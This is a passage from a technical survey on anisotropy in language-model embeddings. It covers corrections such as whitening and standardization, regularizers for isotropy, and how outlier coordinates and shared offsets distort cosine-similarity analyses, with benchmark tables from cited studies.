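where p is the density of a standard normal distribution. The first term pulls the mapped vectors towards the origin. The determinant measures how much g stretches or compresses the space, so the second term stops the flow from shrinking everything to a single point. The result is a cloud that is approximately round, and no information is lost because g is invertible. Over seven similarity benchmarks, the gain averaged 8.16 points and reached 12.70.

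Su and colleagues showed that whitening does about as well as the flow without training a network. The table gives their comparison for BERT-base, where the sentence vector is the average of the first and last layers. The whitening statistics are estimated, and the flow is trained, on either a corpus of natural language inference (NLI) sentences or the benchmark's own sentences, including the test set but without the ratings. The last column averages all seven benchmarks.

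| Correction | Sentences used to fit it | STS-B | SICK-R | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 59.0 | 63.8 | 63.7 |
| BERT-flow | NLI | 58.6 | 65.4 | 65.4 |
| Whitening | NLI | 68.2 | 63.6 | 67.6 |
| BERT-flow | Benchmark | 70.7 | 63.1 | 69.6 |
| Whitening | Benchmark | 71.3 | 60.6 | 69.2 |
| Whitening, top 256 components only | Benchmark | 71.4 | 62.2 | 69.9 |

Whitening with the benchmark's own statistics gained 5.5 points on average but lost 3 points on SICK-R, where the version that keeps only 256 components lost less. For a BERT model already fine-tuned to produce sentence embeddings, the average gain was 1.5 points, from 75.0 to 76.6, again with a loss on SICK-R.

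Su and colleagues justified whitening by arguing that the cosine formula is valid only in an orthonormal basis, and that anisotropic vectors probably come from some other basis. This argument is a hypothesis rather than a derivation. Whitening gives every direction equal weight, but human raters don't necessarily do so, as the drop in performance on SICK-R shows.

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2021) tested four pre-trained models on seven datasets in *WhiteningBERT* and found that whitening consistently improved scores. Averaging the token vectors also worked better than using BERT's special first token, and combining upper and lower layers worked better than using upper layers alone.

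In *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models*, Hämmerl, Fastowski and colleagues (2023) studied sentence matching across languages. Their main test was Tatoeba, in which the model uses cosine similarity to find a sentence's translation among about a thousand candidates. They used XLM-R and multilingual BERT, two models pre-trained on many languages, and a version of XLM-R that other researchers had fine-tuned on translated sentence pairs.

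| Model and correction | Accuracy on Tatoeba |
|---|---|
| XLM-R | 50.4% |
| XLM-R, largest outlier coordinate set to 0 | 53.0% |
| XLM-R, 18 large coordinates set to 0 | 60.1% |
| XLM-R, whitened | 70.0% |
| Multilingual BERT | 37.5% |
| Multilingual BERT, whitened | 45.1% |
| Fine-tuned XLM-R | 85.2% |
| Fine-tuned XLM-R, whitened | 87.4% |

The largest outlier coordinate of XLM-R contributed 0.77 of an average cosine of 0.92, but removing it raised accuracy by less than 3 points. It probably behaves much like the constant +30 in the 101-coordinate example. Whitening raised accuracy by almost 20 points because it also corrected the many smaller inequalities. A cluster-based method that removes each cluster's leading directions separately did about as well, with 69.0%.

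Whitening did not close the gap to the fine-tuned model, and it slightly lowered the fine-tuned model's scores in all four tests on multilingual similarity ratings. Hämmerl and colleagues plotted the embedding space, where Arabic and English sentences, for example, hardly overlapped. Making such a space isotropic helps, but it cannot fully align two languages whose sentence embeddings form clouds of different shapes.

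Whitening is still in use. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) uses it to choose training examples for language models, partly because similarity search requires less computation with shorter vectors. Fihey, Labeau and Mozharovskyi (2026), in *Enhancing Two Steps Textual Anomaly Detection through Anisotropy Mitigation*, report that a simple correction significantly improves the detection of texts from outside a given distribution. They also found that models trained for similarity already have a geometry better suited to this task.

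### When a rank measure beats cosine

A rank measure should help only if a few coordinates determine the cosine. In June 2026, Parupudi tested this with 19 similarity measures without trainable parameters, on 19 models that turn a text into a single vector. The tests used seven datasets of sentence pairs, either rated for similarity or labeled for paraphrase or entailment. For every combination of measure, model and dataset, Parupudi computed the rank correlation between the similarity scores and the ratings or labels.

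The share of variance in the most variable coordinate predicted how much the best alternative measure gained over cosine. Across the 19 models, the rank correlation was 0.86 and the linear correlation was 0.95, or 0.91 without GPT-2, an extreme case. Several models share an architecture and so are not independent, but averaging within model families gave a rank correlation of 0.91. The average cosine was a weaker predictor, with a linear correlation of 0.69. This makes sense, because a harmless constant offset also raises the average cosine.

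On the nine models whose top coordinate held more than 1% of the variance, rank correlation beat cosine by 0.053 on average. Canberra distance did almost as well, with a gain of 0.051. It is the sum of

$$\frac{|u_i-v_i|}{|u_i|+|v_i|}$$

over all coordinates, and each term is at most 1, so no coordinate can dominate it. Euclidean distance squares the differences and was slightly worse than cosine. On the other ten models the best alternative gained only 0.001.

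Parupudi found that most of the effect of removing the leading principal components came from the first few. Across the nine models, removing one component from each cut the advantage of the best alternative by 38%, removing five cut it by 76%, and removing ten cut it by 87%. For GPT-2, removing ten components lowered the advantage from 0.148 to 0.016, whereas it was 0.21 after removing ten random directions.

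Correcting the vectors helped more than changing the measure. Rank correlation on the uncorrected vectors would raise the nine models' average score from 0.324 to about 0.377, while cosine after removing ten components reached 0.417. Parupudi did not test standardization, so the study doesn't show which correction is best.

However, removing ten components lowered the cosine score by about 0.014 on the ten models without a dominant coordinate, because the leading directions of those models carry information about meaning. Removing components also does not make a plain language model equal to one fine-tuned for similarity. Those ten models, most of them fine-tuned, scored 0.602 on average without any correction. A sensible procedure is to measure the top coordinate's share of the variance first and to correct only if it is large.

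### Too few samples

Whitening requires estimating far more numbers than the other corrections. Embeddings with 768 coordinates have 768 means and 768 standard deviations, but their covariance matrix has 295,296 distinct entries. With 4,096 coordinates, the matrix has about 8.4 million.

Whitening can destroy all the information in a sample that has no more vectors than coordinates. For example, whitening three points in a plane makes their variance equal in both directions, which is possible only if they become the corners of an equilateral triangle. Every pair then has a cosine of −0.5, whatever the original points were. More generally, whitening N vectors that span N − 1 directions gives every pair a cosine of −1/(N − 1).

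This matters in practice for small benchmarks. Hämmerl and colleagues used four multilingual similarity tests and computed the transformation separately for each. Each test has 250 sentence pairs, or 500 sentences, while XLM-R's vectors have 768 coordinates. Plain whitening of all 500 sentences together would give every pair the same cosine, −0.002, so the improvements they report for XLM-R probably depend on how the computation treated directions without variance, or on whitening each language separately.

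A somewhat larger sample gives a result that looks normal but is still unreliable. Suppose the true variance is 1 in each of 768 directions and we estimate the covariance from 1,000 vectors. Random matrix theory predicts that the estimated variances along the principal components will range from about 0.015 to 3.5. Whitening would then stretch the weakest estimated direction about eightfold and shrink the strongest by almost half, although the true variances are equal. With 100,000 vectors, the estimates would range only from about 0.83 to 1.18.

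### Noise in weak directions

Even with a perfect covariance estimate, whitening amplifies directions that have little variance. If these directions are mostly noise, each one then counts as much as any other. Suppose embeddings have 100 directions of variance 1, in which related pairs have a cosine of 0.5, and 668 directions of pure noise with variance 0.0001. Before whitening, the noise adds only 0.07 to an average squared length of 100. After whitening, it accounts for 668 of 768, and the average cosine of related pairs falls to 0.065. The cosines of unrelated pairs have a standard deviation of 0.036, so many of them now score higher than related pairs.

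The truncated whitening of Su and colleagues keeps only the k components with the largest variance, with k set to 256 for BERT-base and 384 for BERT-large. All-but-the-top does the opposite, discarding the largest components and keeping the small ones. Both methods can work because truncated whitening rescales the large components so that they no longer dominate. A smaller k also saves storage and speeds up search, but k is one more setting to choose, and the best value differs between models.

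Another remedy is shrinkage, a standard technique in statistics for covariance matrices estimated from small samples. It mixes the estimated matrix with a simpler one before whitening:

$$C_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,C+\alpha\,\bar\lambda I$$

Here λ̄ is the average variance over all directions, I is the identity matrix and α lies between 0 and 1. Setting α = 0 gives ordinary whitening, while α = 1 only rescales the centred vectors, so the cosines are the same as after mean subtraction. In the example with 668 noisy directions, α = 0.1 raises the smallest variances from 0.0001 to about 0.013. The noise then accounts for 4% of the squared length, and related pairs have a cosine of 0.48.

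For models with outlier coordinates, it may be better to mix C with its diagonal, which holds the variance of each coordinate. At α = 1 this gives standardization instead of mean subtraction, so no choice of α leaves the outliers in place. Researchers should choose α on data not used for evaluation.

Standardization has the same problem to a lesser degree. It gives a coordinate that barely varies the same weight as an informative one, which may be one reason it did not help in BERT's early layers.

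### Statistics from the wrong corpus

A mean or covariance matrix depends on the texts used to estimate it. In a comparison by Su and colleagues, BERT-flow scored 58.6 on STS-B when fitted to NLI sentences, slightly below the uncorrected vectors, and 70.7 when fitted to the benchmark's own sentences. Whitening was less sensitive to this choice, scoring 68.2 and 71.3 respectively.

Outlier coordinates make such mismatches worse because they often depend on punctuation and position. Suppose a coordinate is close to 30 at ordinary words, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and −30 at full stops. A researcher who removes punctuation before computing the statistics will estimate a standard deviation of 0.1. A full stop in the evaluation text then gets a standardized value of −600, a far worse outlier than the original. Standardized values can also depend on sequence length. A coordinate that is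 extreme only at the first token has a standardized value there of about 11 if the sample consists of 128-token sequences and about 32 if it consists of 1,000-token sequences.

Fitting the correction to the evaluation data avoids the mismatch, but it makes the similarity of two sentences depend on which other sentences are in the dataset. Mu and Viswanath make this point about an earlier method that removes the top direction of each benchmark's sentence vectors. That direction may encode what the benchmark's sentences have in common, such as being news headlines or tweets. They computed their directions from the whole vocabulary instead, so the same correction applies to every dataset. A system that receives one query at a time has no evaluation set to fit, so it must store statistics from an earlier sample, which should resemble the queries in genre, length, language and punctuation.

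## Whether a more isotropic space is a better one

Correcting embeddings after extraction changes how a researcher compares them but leaves the model unchanged. Other researchers have tried to make the model itself more isotropic, expecting it to work better. They assume that a model which uses all directions evenly can represent more than one whose vectors crowd into a narrow cone, and that the cosine between evenly spread vectors reflects meaning rather than a shared offset or a few dominant directions. If both assumptions hold, training or post-processing should spread the vectors out.

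The gains from standardization and whitening support the similarity premise, which is about the measure an analyst uses to compare embeddings. The capacity premise needs separate evidence because it is about the model itself.

### Does an uneven space hold less?

An anisotropic space doesn't necessarily hold less information. Whitening is invertible as long as every direction has some variance, so anything a linear layer can compute from whitened vectors it can also compute from the originals, with different weights. For example, if one feature has a standard deviation of 10 and another 0.1, a layer can multiply the second by 100 and then treat both alike. A common offset is even easier to correct, because a constant bias cancels it.

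The capacity premise therefore needs a further condition, such as limited numerical precision. If a computer rounds both features to the nearest 0.5, it erases the second one but barely affects the first. Weight decay during training can be another such condition, because it penalizes the large weights that recover a weak feature.

### Training for isotropy

In 2019 Gao and colleagues proposed a penalty on the average cosine between the output vectors of the vocabulary, and they reported modest gains. For N vectors scaled to length 1, the penalty is

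$$\frac{\lambda}{N^2}\sum_i\sum_{j\neq i}\hat w_i\cdot\hat w_j=\lambda\Big(|m|^2-\frac1N\Big)$$

where m is again the mean of the unit vectors. The penalty therefore acts only on the length of m, so even the near-line cloud described earlier can reach the minimum.

Rudman and Eickhoff (2023), in *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, observed this in practice. They applied the same penalty to the last-layer embeddings of BERT, DistilBERT and ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, during fine-tuning. The penalty moved the mean, mostly in a single coordinate, but after fine-tuning on a sentiment task, all three models still had IsoScores between 0.004 and 0.007.

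The clearest recent support for the capacity premise comes from Liu and colleagues, who found that small models suffer most from embedding condensation. They suggest that larger models do better in language tasks because they resist it. To test this, they added a dispersion loss to the ordinary training loss:

$$L_{\text{disp}}=\log\sum_{i\neq j}\exp\Big(-\frac{\theta_{ij}}{\pi\tau}\Big)$$

Here θᵢⱼ is the angle between the embeddings of tokens i and j in the same text, and τ is a temperature. With τ = 1, a pair of vectors pointing the same way contributes 1 to the sum, a perpendicular pair 0.61 and an opposite pair 0.37. Unlike the average cosine, this loss differs between a line and an even cloud. On a line through the origin, half the pairs are parallel and half opposite, so the average contribution is 0.68, compared with 0.61 for the even cloud. But the loss is nearly the same for a cloud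 that fills 100 of 768 directions as for one that fills all 768, because the vectors are nearly perpendicular in both.

Liu and colleagues continued training four released models on 200 million tokens of Wikipedia text, with three random seeds. The table gives the average score on ten language understanding benchmarks.

| Model | Before | After training with the ordinary loss | After training with the dispersion loss added |
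|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 34.35 | 34.95 | 35.61 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 37.80 | 38.55 | 39.35 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 44.11 | 45.93 | 47.45 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 53.18 | 54.57 | 55.68 |

The dispersion loss added between 0.7 and 1.5 points to the gain from ordinary training. The figure for GPT-2 is probably a little high, because Liu and colleagues chose the weight and temperature of the loss based on GPT-2's average on the same ten benchmarks. The six other settings they tried gained only 0.3 to 0.5 points.

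It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the geometry. Active forgetting periodically resets the token embeddings during training and was not designed to spread vectors out. It raised GPT-2's score to 35.36, which is not significantly below the score with the dispersion loss. But on Qwen3-1.7B, active forgetting did worse than ordinary training, so generic regularization is unlikely to explain the whole effect. A decorrelation loss, which penalizes correlations between coordinates and so acts on the covariance, gained less than the dispersion loss on all four models.

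Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-0.6B from scratch on 156 billion tokens, with and without the dispersion loss. With the loss, the average score across ten benchmarks was higher, at 36.01 compared with 34.84, but scores fell on four of them. Much of the increase came from a 7.4-point gain on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Without TruthfulQA, the average gain would be about 0.5. They report no error bars for this experiment. Most of the scores are multiples of 0.5, as they would be on tests of 200 questions, and a score on such a test has a standard error of about 3 points, so the result is encouraging but weak.

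### Does isotropy improve trained transformers?

*On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers* tests the capacity premise on models that are already trained. It compares Gao and colleagues' penalty, BERT-flow's normalizing flow, and spectrum control, which pushes the singular values of the output vectors towards a slowly declining curve. The study fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT three times in each condition on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. Only two of about 100 comparisons with the uncalibrated models showed a significant improvement, and a test at the 5% level would produce two or three by chance even if calibration had no effect.

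For translation and summarization, the study also measured the isotropy of the output vectors with a score called I₁, which is 1 for a perfectly even set. The table shows some of the results. BLEU and ROUGE-1 measure overlap with human-written reference texts.

| Method | English–Romanian BLEU | I₁ | Summarization ROUGE-1 | I₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 26.15 | 0.88 | 38.21 | 0.95 |
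| Cosine penalty | 26.07 | 0.88 | 38.21 | 0.95 |
| Spectrum control (polynomial curve) | 22.94 | 1.00 | 37.36 | 0.99 |

The cosine penalty did not change I₁ and hardly changed the scores. The flow, tested on smaller datasets, also left I₁ almost the same and took 5 to 10 times as much compute to train. These results can't show whether isotropy helps, because neither method made the space more isotropic. Spectrum control did, and performance fell. But it also stopped some models from learning at all on GLUE, where they predicted the same class for every input, so the drop could come from forcing new singular values on a pre-trained model rather than from isotropy. *Shrink the longest* (2025) likewise describes these methods as poorly suited to fine-tuning pre-trained models.

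Rudman and Eickhoff changed isotropy in both directions. Their method, I-STAR, adds a term to the fine-tuning loss:

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,(1-\text{IsoScore}^{*})$$

A positive λ makes the embeddings more isotropic and a negative λ makes them less so. IsoScore\* is a version of IsoScore for small batches. To reduce the bias of small samples, it mixes the batch's covariance matrix with one from 250,000 tokens of the training data.

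"Stable Anisotropic Regularization" reports results for BERT, ALBERT and DistilBERT fine-tuned on nine tasks, with five random seeds each. With a negative λ, which makes the space less isotropic, I-STAR's average score was higher than ordinary fine-tuning in 21 of 27 cases, equal in one and lower in five. The median gain was only about 0.3 points, and I-STAR had 24 extra combinations of λ and the mixing weight to choose from. That wider search can produce a gain of this size by itself if the researchers chose the settings on the data they report. A stronger result is that, for most models and tasks, performance tended to fall as isotropy rose across the range of λ.

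Rudman and Eickhoff relate this to work outside language processing, which found that networks perform better when their later layers compress data into fewer dimensions. In their own models, a higher IsoScore\* was associated with a higher intrinsic dimensionality. However, they computed the score on tokens pooled from all layers, so I-STAR could also lower it by moving the layers' means apart, without concentrating the variance within any layer. They note that fine-tuning leaves little time to reorganize a model, so isotropy from the start of pre-training might have a different effect.

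Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, come closer to testing that possibility. They trained 108 small models on 8 to 128 billion tokens and varied the model size, batch size, weight decay and learning rate. They measured the effective rank of the matrix of output vectors, which they define from its singular values σₖ:

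$$R=\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k\log p_k\Big),\qquad p_k=\frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j\sigma_j}$$

If k singular values are equal and the rest are 0, R is k. Like the participation ratio, R measures how many directions are in use. They divide R by its largest possible value.

Models with a higher effective rank usually had a lower loss, but the relation was loose. Among the models with 28 million parameters (not counting embeddings), those with a loss near 5 had effective ranks ranging from 40% to 80% of the maximum. Larger batches raised the effective rank but did not reliably improve the model. Lower weight decay reduced the effective rank and had no consistent effect on performance. A correlation across models can therefore arise because the same training settings affect both effective rank and loss.

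Very small Pythia models get worse near the end of training, and earlier work attributed this to the low rank of their output vectors. Kulkarni and colleagues trained a model with nearly the same design as the 14-million-parameter Pythia, and neither its loss nor its rank deteriorated. When they trained the same design on fewer tokens with a smaller batch, its rank fell far below that of the first version but its loss still did not get worse, so low rank is not enough to cause the decline.

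Low rank did hurt performance when the weights were stored with fewer bits. Some of the smallest models, trained with low weight decay, performed well despite an extremely low effective rank but deteriorated severely after this compression. This fits the condition about numerical precision, since the full-precision models could still use their weak directions.

### The conflict between even spread and clusters

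The argument of Mickus and Attieh is that some tasks need a shape that an isotropic cloud cannot have. They start with the silhouette score, which measures how well labelled points form clusters. For each point, cohesion is the average distance to the other points with the same label, and separation is the smallest average distance to the points of any other label. The silhouette is

$$\frac{\text{separation}-\text{cohesion}}{\max(\text{separation},\text{cohesion})}$$

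A high score requires large distances between clusters and small distances within them.

They then express isotropy through the same distances. The variance Vᵢ along principal component i is half the average squared difference between two points along it. The IsoScore is highest when the list of variances is proportional to (1, …, 1), that is, when the cosine

$$\frac{\sum_i V_i}{\sqrt d\,\sqrt{\sum_i V_i^2}}$$

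equals 1. Mickus and Attieh drop the denominator, which leaves the sum of all variances, or equivalently the sum of all squared distances between points. To maximize that sum one must push every pair of points apart, including pairs with the same label, whereas the silhouette requires those pairs to be close. They conclude that both can be at their maximum only if no two points share a label.

Linear classification leads to the same conflict. A linear classifier scores a point x for a class by its dot product with the class vector c, and

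$$x\cdot c=\tfrac12\big(|x|^2+|c|^2-|x-c|^2\big)$$

If the lengths are fixed, a point's score rises as it moves towards its class vector. The best arrangement puts all points of a class in the same place, forming a perfect cluster.

Dropping the denominator is the weak step, as Mickus and Attieh partly acknowledge. Doubling every coordinate quadruples the sum of squared distances but leaves IsoScore unchanged, so the sum does not measure isotropy.

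A bound on the IsoScore gives a more exact version of the conflict. If every class collapses to a single point, k classes span at most k − 1 directions, so the participation ratio is at most k − 1 and, in d dimensions,

$$\text{IsoScore}\le\frac{k-2}{d-1}$$

For two classes the limit is 0, and for three classes in 384 dimensions it is 0.003. With more classes than dimensions, the limit no longer applies. The objection is therefore strong for fine-tuning with a few labels but weaker for next-token prediction, where the model chooses among tens of thousands of classes.

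Mickus and Attieh tested their argument by training sentence and word embeddings directly, together with a linear classifier, on four labelled datasets. The silhouette score rose during training and the IsoScore fell, with correlations between −0.81 and −0.98. Results were similar on eight GLUE tasks with three sentence-embedding models. These results confirm the direction of the effect, but the size of the correlations means little, because any two quantities that change steadily in opposite directions during training will have a strong negative correlation. Mickus and Attieh did not test whether a more isotropic space would have classified new examples worse. They concede that isotropy could work as a regularizer by preventing a model from specializing to one set of labels.

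### How much of the disagreement comes from the measure

The studies used the word isotropy for different properties, and often of different vectors.

| Study | Vectors | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Tokens of one text | Pairwise cosines | Less alignment, better average scores |
| *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers* | Output vectors of the vocabulary | I₁ and a related score | More isotropy, worse translation and summaries |
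| Rudman and Eickhoff | Tokens pooled from all layers | IsoScore\* | Less isotropy, slightly better fine-tuning |
| Mickus and Attieh | Sentence and word embeddings | IsoScore | Isotropy falls during classification training |
| Kulkarni and colleagues | Mostly output vectors | Effective rank | Loose relation to performance |

Liu and colleagues' result is compatible with Rudman and Eickhoff's, because a model can reduce the common offset, which lowers the cosines, while also concentrating the variance, which lowers the IsoScore.

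Results conflict on whether reducing the offset helps. In Rudman and Eickhoff's experiments, Gao and colleagues' penalty reduced the offset, and ALBERT lost about 5 points on two of the nine tasks. The dispersion loss also acts on the offset, yet it improved models. Timing may explain the difference, since Rudman and Eickhoff fine-tuned for a single task and the dispersion-loss group trained on general text, but neither group compared the two settings.

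The choice of measure matters even for a single set of models. In the output vectors that Kulkarni and colleagues studied, effective rank and average cosine were monotonically but non-linearly related, so the cosine added little information. The partition score varied little and was largely unrelated to both, so a study that relied on it alone could have missed large differences in shape.

### Harm to the model and harm to the instrument

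A transformer's attention compares tokens through learned matrices, and its output layer takes dot products with learned vectors. Neither computes the cosine between two embeddings, and both can give little weight to a coordinate that dominates that cosine. An average cosine of 0.95 can therefore mislead an analyst without harming the model.

The difference between fixed and trained scoring is clearest in semantic similarity. Whitening BERT's sentence vectors raised their STS-B score by about 12 points when the sentence pairs were scored by cosine similarity. When Rudman and Eickhoff fine-tuned models to predict the same benchmark's ratings, lower isotropy slightly helped two of the three models.

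When a search engine ranks documents by cosine, any flaw in cosine as a measure of similarity also affects the rankings. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) cites evidence that contrastive training makes embeddings more isotropic and better for such uses, and that greater isotropy has improved retrieval. Mickus and Attieh offer a reason: ranking needs graded scores, and separate clusters create sudden jumps in the cosine. But they also cite a case in which researchers fine-tuned a model for similarity on pairs of sentences, and enforcing isotropy made it worse.

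Grouping texts by topic requires clusters, so by this argument isotropy should help little there. Mickus and Attieh report that Ait-Saada and Nadif found in 2023 that high anisotropy gave good clusterings. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* describes the same study more cautiously, as evidence that more isotropy does not necessarily improve clustering, and suggests that the best level of isotropy depends on the task.

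## How the geometry distorts similarity-based analyses

Many conclusions about language models are based on raw cosine similarities or closely related measures. An offset shared by all embeddings, an outlier coordinate, and variance concentrated in a few directions distort these analyses in different ways, so a correction that fixes one result may not fix another.

### Four separate errors

In an anisotropic layer, unrelated items can have very high cosines. Holmström and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.99 between random tokens in Qwen3-8B. If an English word and its Turkish translation had a cosine of 0.97 in that setting, they would be less similar than the average random pair, even though 0.97 looks like strong evidence of a shared representation.

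Ranking similarity scores instead of using their raw values does not always avoid the distortion, because a single coordinate may determine the ranking. When Timkey and van Schijndel deleted one coordinate from BERT's layer 11, the recomputed cosines explained only about 5% of the variance in the original ones. A word's nearest neighbours in that layer may therefore be tokens with a similar value in that coordinate, regardless of meaning.

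Comparisons between layers or models go wrong when the baseline, the average cosine between random words, differs. If an analyst counts two words as similar when their cosine is above 0.8, most random pairs would probably pass in GPT-2's last layer, where the average cosine is 0.885, but few would in BERT's, where it is 0.370. Comparing Ethayarajh's adjusted self-similarity across layers leads to a subtler version of the same error, because its maximum falls as the baseline rises.

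Analysts also project embeddings onto the leading principal components before comparing them, which keeps the directions with the most variance but not necessarily the informative ones. Suppose one direction has a variance of 1,000 and separates the first token of each text from the rest, while another has a variance of 10 and separates French from English. A projection that keeps 98% of the variance drops the second direction, so French and English become indistinguishable.

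### Sentence position and word position in BERT

Mickus, Paperno and colleagues (2019), in *What do you mean, BERT?*, argued that only differences in meaning should change a word's vector if the space represents meaning. BERT's design makes this unlikely. Its training examples consist of two sentences, and the model adds one learned vector to every token of the first sentence and another to every token of the second. Mickus and colleagues showed that a token's final embedding can be written as

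$$o=\tilde o+\Big(\prod_l \frac{g_l}{\sigma_l}\Big)\odot s$$

Here s is the sentence vector, g_l holds the learned weights of the l-th layer normalization, σ_l is the standard deviation it divides by, õ is everything else, and ⊙ is coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. The second term shifts all tokens of a sentence in roughly the same direction. The formula does not prove that this shift survives, because õ also depends on s and later layers could cancel the shift. But Mickus and colleagues report that sentence position noticeably affects the embeddings and distorts their similarities.

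For example, suppose the meaning-related part of each vector has a squared length of 100, and the meaning-related parts of two occurrences of a word have a dot product of 50. Suppose also that tokens in first sentences have an added shift of squared length 20, perpendicular to the meaning-related parts, and tokens in second sentences have the opposite shift. The two occurrences then have a cosine of 70/120 = 0.58 if they have the same shift and 30/120 = 0.25 if they have opposite shifts. If the two groups have the same number of tokens, subtracting the overall mean does not remove this effect, because the shifts cancel in the mean. Subtracting a separate mean for first and second sentences does remove it.

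This work concerns the effect of which sentence a word is in, though Timkey and van Schijndel cite it as evidence that similarity in BERT is sensitive to word position. They tested the first position of the input and full stops but did not repeat the sentence experiment. The sentence effect is limited to models that add sentence vectors, so it does not occur in GPT-2 or Llama. Analysts can avoid it in BERT by entering one sentence at a time.

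*Using Paraphrases to Study Properties of Contextual Embeddings* (2022) tested whether similarity depends on word position by comparing the same word in two phrases with the same meaning. For example, the cosine between "action" in "plans of action for the implementation" and in "action plan for the implementation" was only 0.28. In BERT's last layer, similarity fell as the change in position grew, with a rank correlation of −0.29. The paper suggests that the embeddings may encode syntactic structure. But a word that changes position often changes grammatical role too, and the correlation cannot separate the two effects. The cosines were also computed on raw vectors, and repeating the measurement on standardized vectors would show how much of the effect comes from outlier coordinates.

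### Quality that seems to fall in late layers

Three findings from 2020 suggested that the last layers of language models represent language less well than the middle ones. Bommasani and colleagues found little or no correlation between similarities in the last layers and human ratings of word pairs. Zhang and colleagues scored machine translations with a measure based on cosine similarity, and its agreement with human judges dropped sharply when it was computed from the final layers. Davis and van Schijndel found human-like expectations about implicit causality in the middle layers of GPT-2 and TransformerXL, which the final layers obscured. Implicit causality is the tendency of some verbs to make readers expect a particular person to be the cause. After "Sally frightened Mary because she", most readers take "she" to be Sally.

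Timkey and van Schijndel re-tested only the finding about word pairs, which disappeared after standardization. They suggest that outlier coordinates also explain the other two findings, but they did not rerun those experiments.

Even without correction, quality did not always decline. Mickus and colleagues averaged each word's last-layer embeddings in BERT-large and compared raw cosines with human ratings of 2,290 word pairs. The rank correlation was 0.705, higher than the 0.669 for word2vec. The two studies used different word pairs, and a few coordinates may also have less influence in BERT-large.

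Davis and van Schijndel used representational similarity analysis, which computes the similarity of every pair of items in a model, does the same for another description of the items, and correlates the two sets of similarities. The explanation is plausible for their result because they measured similarity with Pearson correlation, which is the cosine after subtracting each vector's own average over its coordinates. This subtraction hardly affects an outlier coordinate. In XLNet's last layer, it would lower the dominant coordinate's mean of 180 by only about 0.15. GPT-2 also has dominant coordinates in its last layer, but Timkey and van Schijndel did not measure TransformerXL.

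### Underestimated similarity of frequent words

Baselines can also differ between words in the same layer. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2022) used 5,423 sentence pairs from the Word-in-Context dataset, labeled by experts for whether a target word has the same meaning in both sentences. The word's embeddings were averaged over BERT's last four layers, and the meaning was predicted to be the same when the cosine exceeded 0.8, a threshold tuned on the training pairs. This rule was right for 66% of the development pairs. Among the 10% of examples with the most frequent words, experts judged that the meaning was the same in 54%, but the rule predicted this for only 25%.

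Frequent words tend to have more senses, which could legitimately lower the cosine similarity between their uses. Zhou and colleagues therefore controlled for the number of dictionary senses, the part of speech and whether the word had the same form in both sentences. Higher frequency was still associated with lower cosine similarity, both for pairs with the same meaning and for pairs with different meanings. They found the same in a dataset of similarity ratings that includes pairs of different words.

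Zhou and colleagues base their explanation on how widely a word's embeddings spread. For 39,621 words, they computed the radius of the smallest ball that contains ten occurrences, and this radius rose with the logarithm of the word's frequency (a correlation of 0.62). They argued in two dimensions that a larger ball has a smaller share of its points within a fixed angle of a target vector. The argument assumes the target vector touches the edge of the ball at every size. If the ball's centre stays at a fixed distance from the origin, it must then turn away from the target as the ball grows, and this alone lowers the cosine. They also acknowledge that the argument does not explain why frequent words are less similar to themselves.

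Outlier coordinates might explain part of the effect, since Puccetti and colleagues found that the values of these coordinates in BERT correlate with token frequency. Suppose one coordinate is 30 for rare words and 20 for frequent words, and the other coordinates have a squared length of 100 for each word and a dot product of 50 for related pairs. Related rare words then have a cosine of 950/1,000 = 0.95, and related frequent words have a cosine of 450/500 = 0.90. A threshold of 0.92 would accept the rare pair and reject the frequent pair, although the words in each pair are equally close in meaning.

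Zhou and colleagues left such corrections to future work. When they added frequency to a regression that predicts human ratings from the cosine, the explained variance rose only from 44.3% to 44.6%. *Word Embedding for Social Sciences* (2022), a survey, reports that a later method resolves the underestimation by discounting the length of a word's vector according to its frequency. Dividing by smaller lengths raises the score, so if both lengths are reduced by 10%, a cosine of 0.75 becomes 0.93. The method in effect gives frequent words a separate baseline and does not explain what causes the underestimation.

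### Measuring what languages share

Holmström and colleagues provide the broadest test of how anisotropy affects similarity measures. They computed four measures of how similarly a model represents different languages, using 21 models from the BLOOM, XGLM, OPT, Qwen3 and SmolLM3 families. OPT, trained mostly on English, serves as the non-multilingual baseline.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares sentences. X and Y hold the embeddings of the same 1,012 sentences in two languages, one row per sentence, after subtracting each coordinate's mean:

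$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|}$$

The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score is high if sentences that are similar in one language are also similar in the other.

Average neuron correlation also uses parallel sentences. For each coordinate, it computes the absolute Pearson correlation between the values in the two languages, then averages over coordinates. Pearson correlation subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so the measure already standardizes the coordinates.

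The mixture score uses 10,000 individual tokens from each of ten languages. The method projects them onto the principal components that explain 98% of the variance and fits one Gaussian distribution per language. The score is the share of tokens that are more probable under another language's Gaussian than under their own.

Interlingual local overlap, or neighbourhood overlap, uses the same tokens but no projection. It finds each token's five nearest neighbours by cosine similarity. For each language, B is the share of tokens whose neighbours include at least three other languages, and R is the share of other languages that appear among the neighbours of at least one token. The score is 2BR/(B + R), averaged over languages. If R is 1, Qwen3-8B's score of 0.63 means that about 46% of tokens have neighbours from at least three other languages.

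To validate the measures, Holmström and colleagues fine-tuned every model on English data and tested it in up to nine other languages on five tasks, including reading comprehension and topic classification. The transfer score is the average over the tasks.

| Model | CKA | Mixture score | Neuron correlation | Neighbourhood overlap | Transfer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
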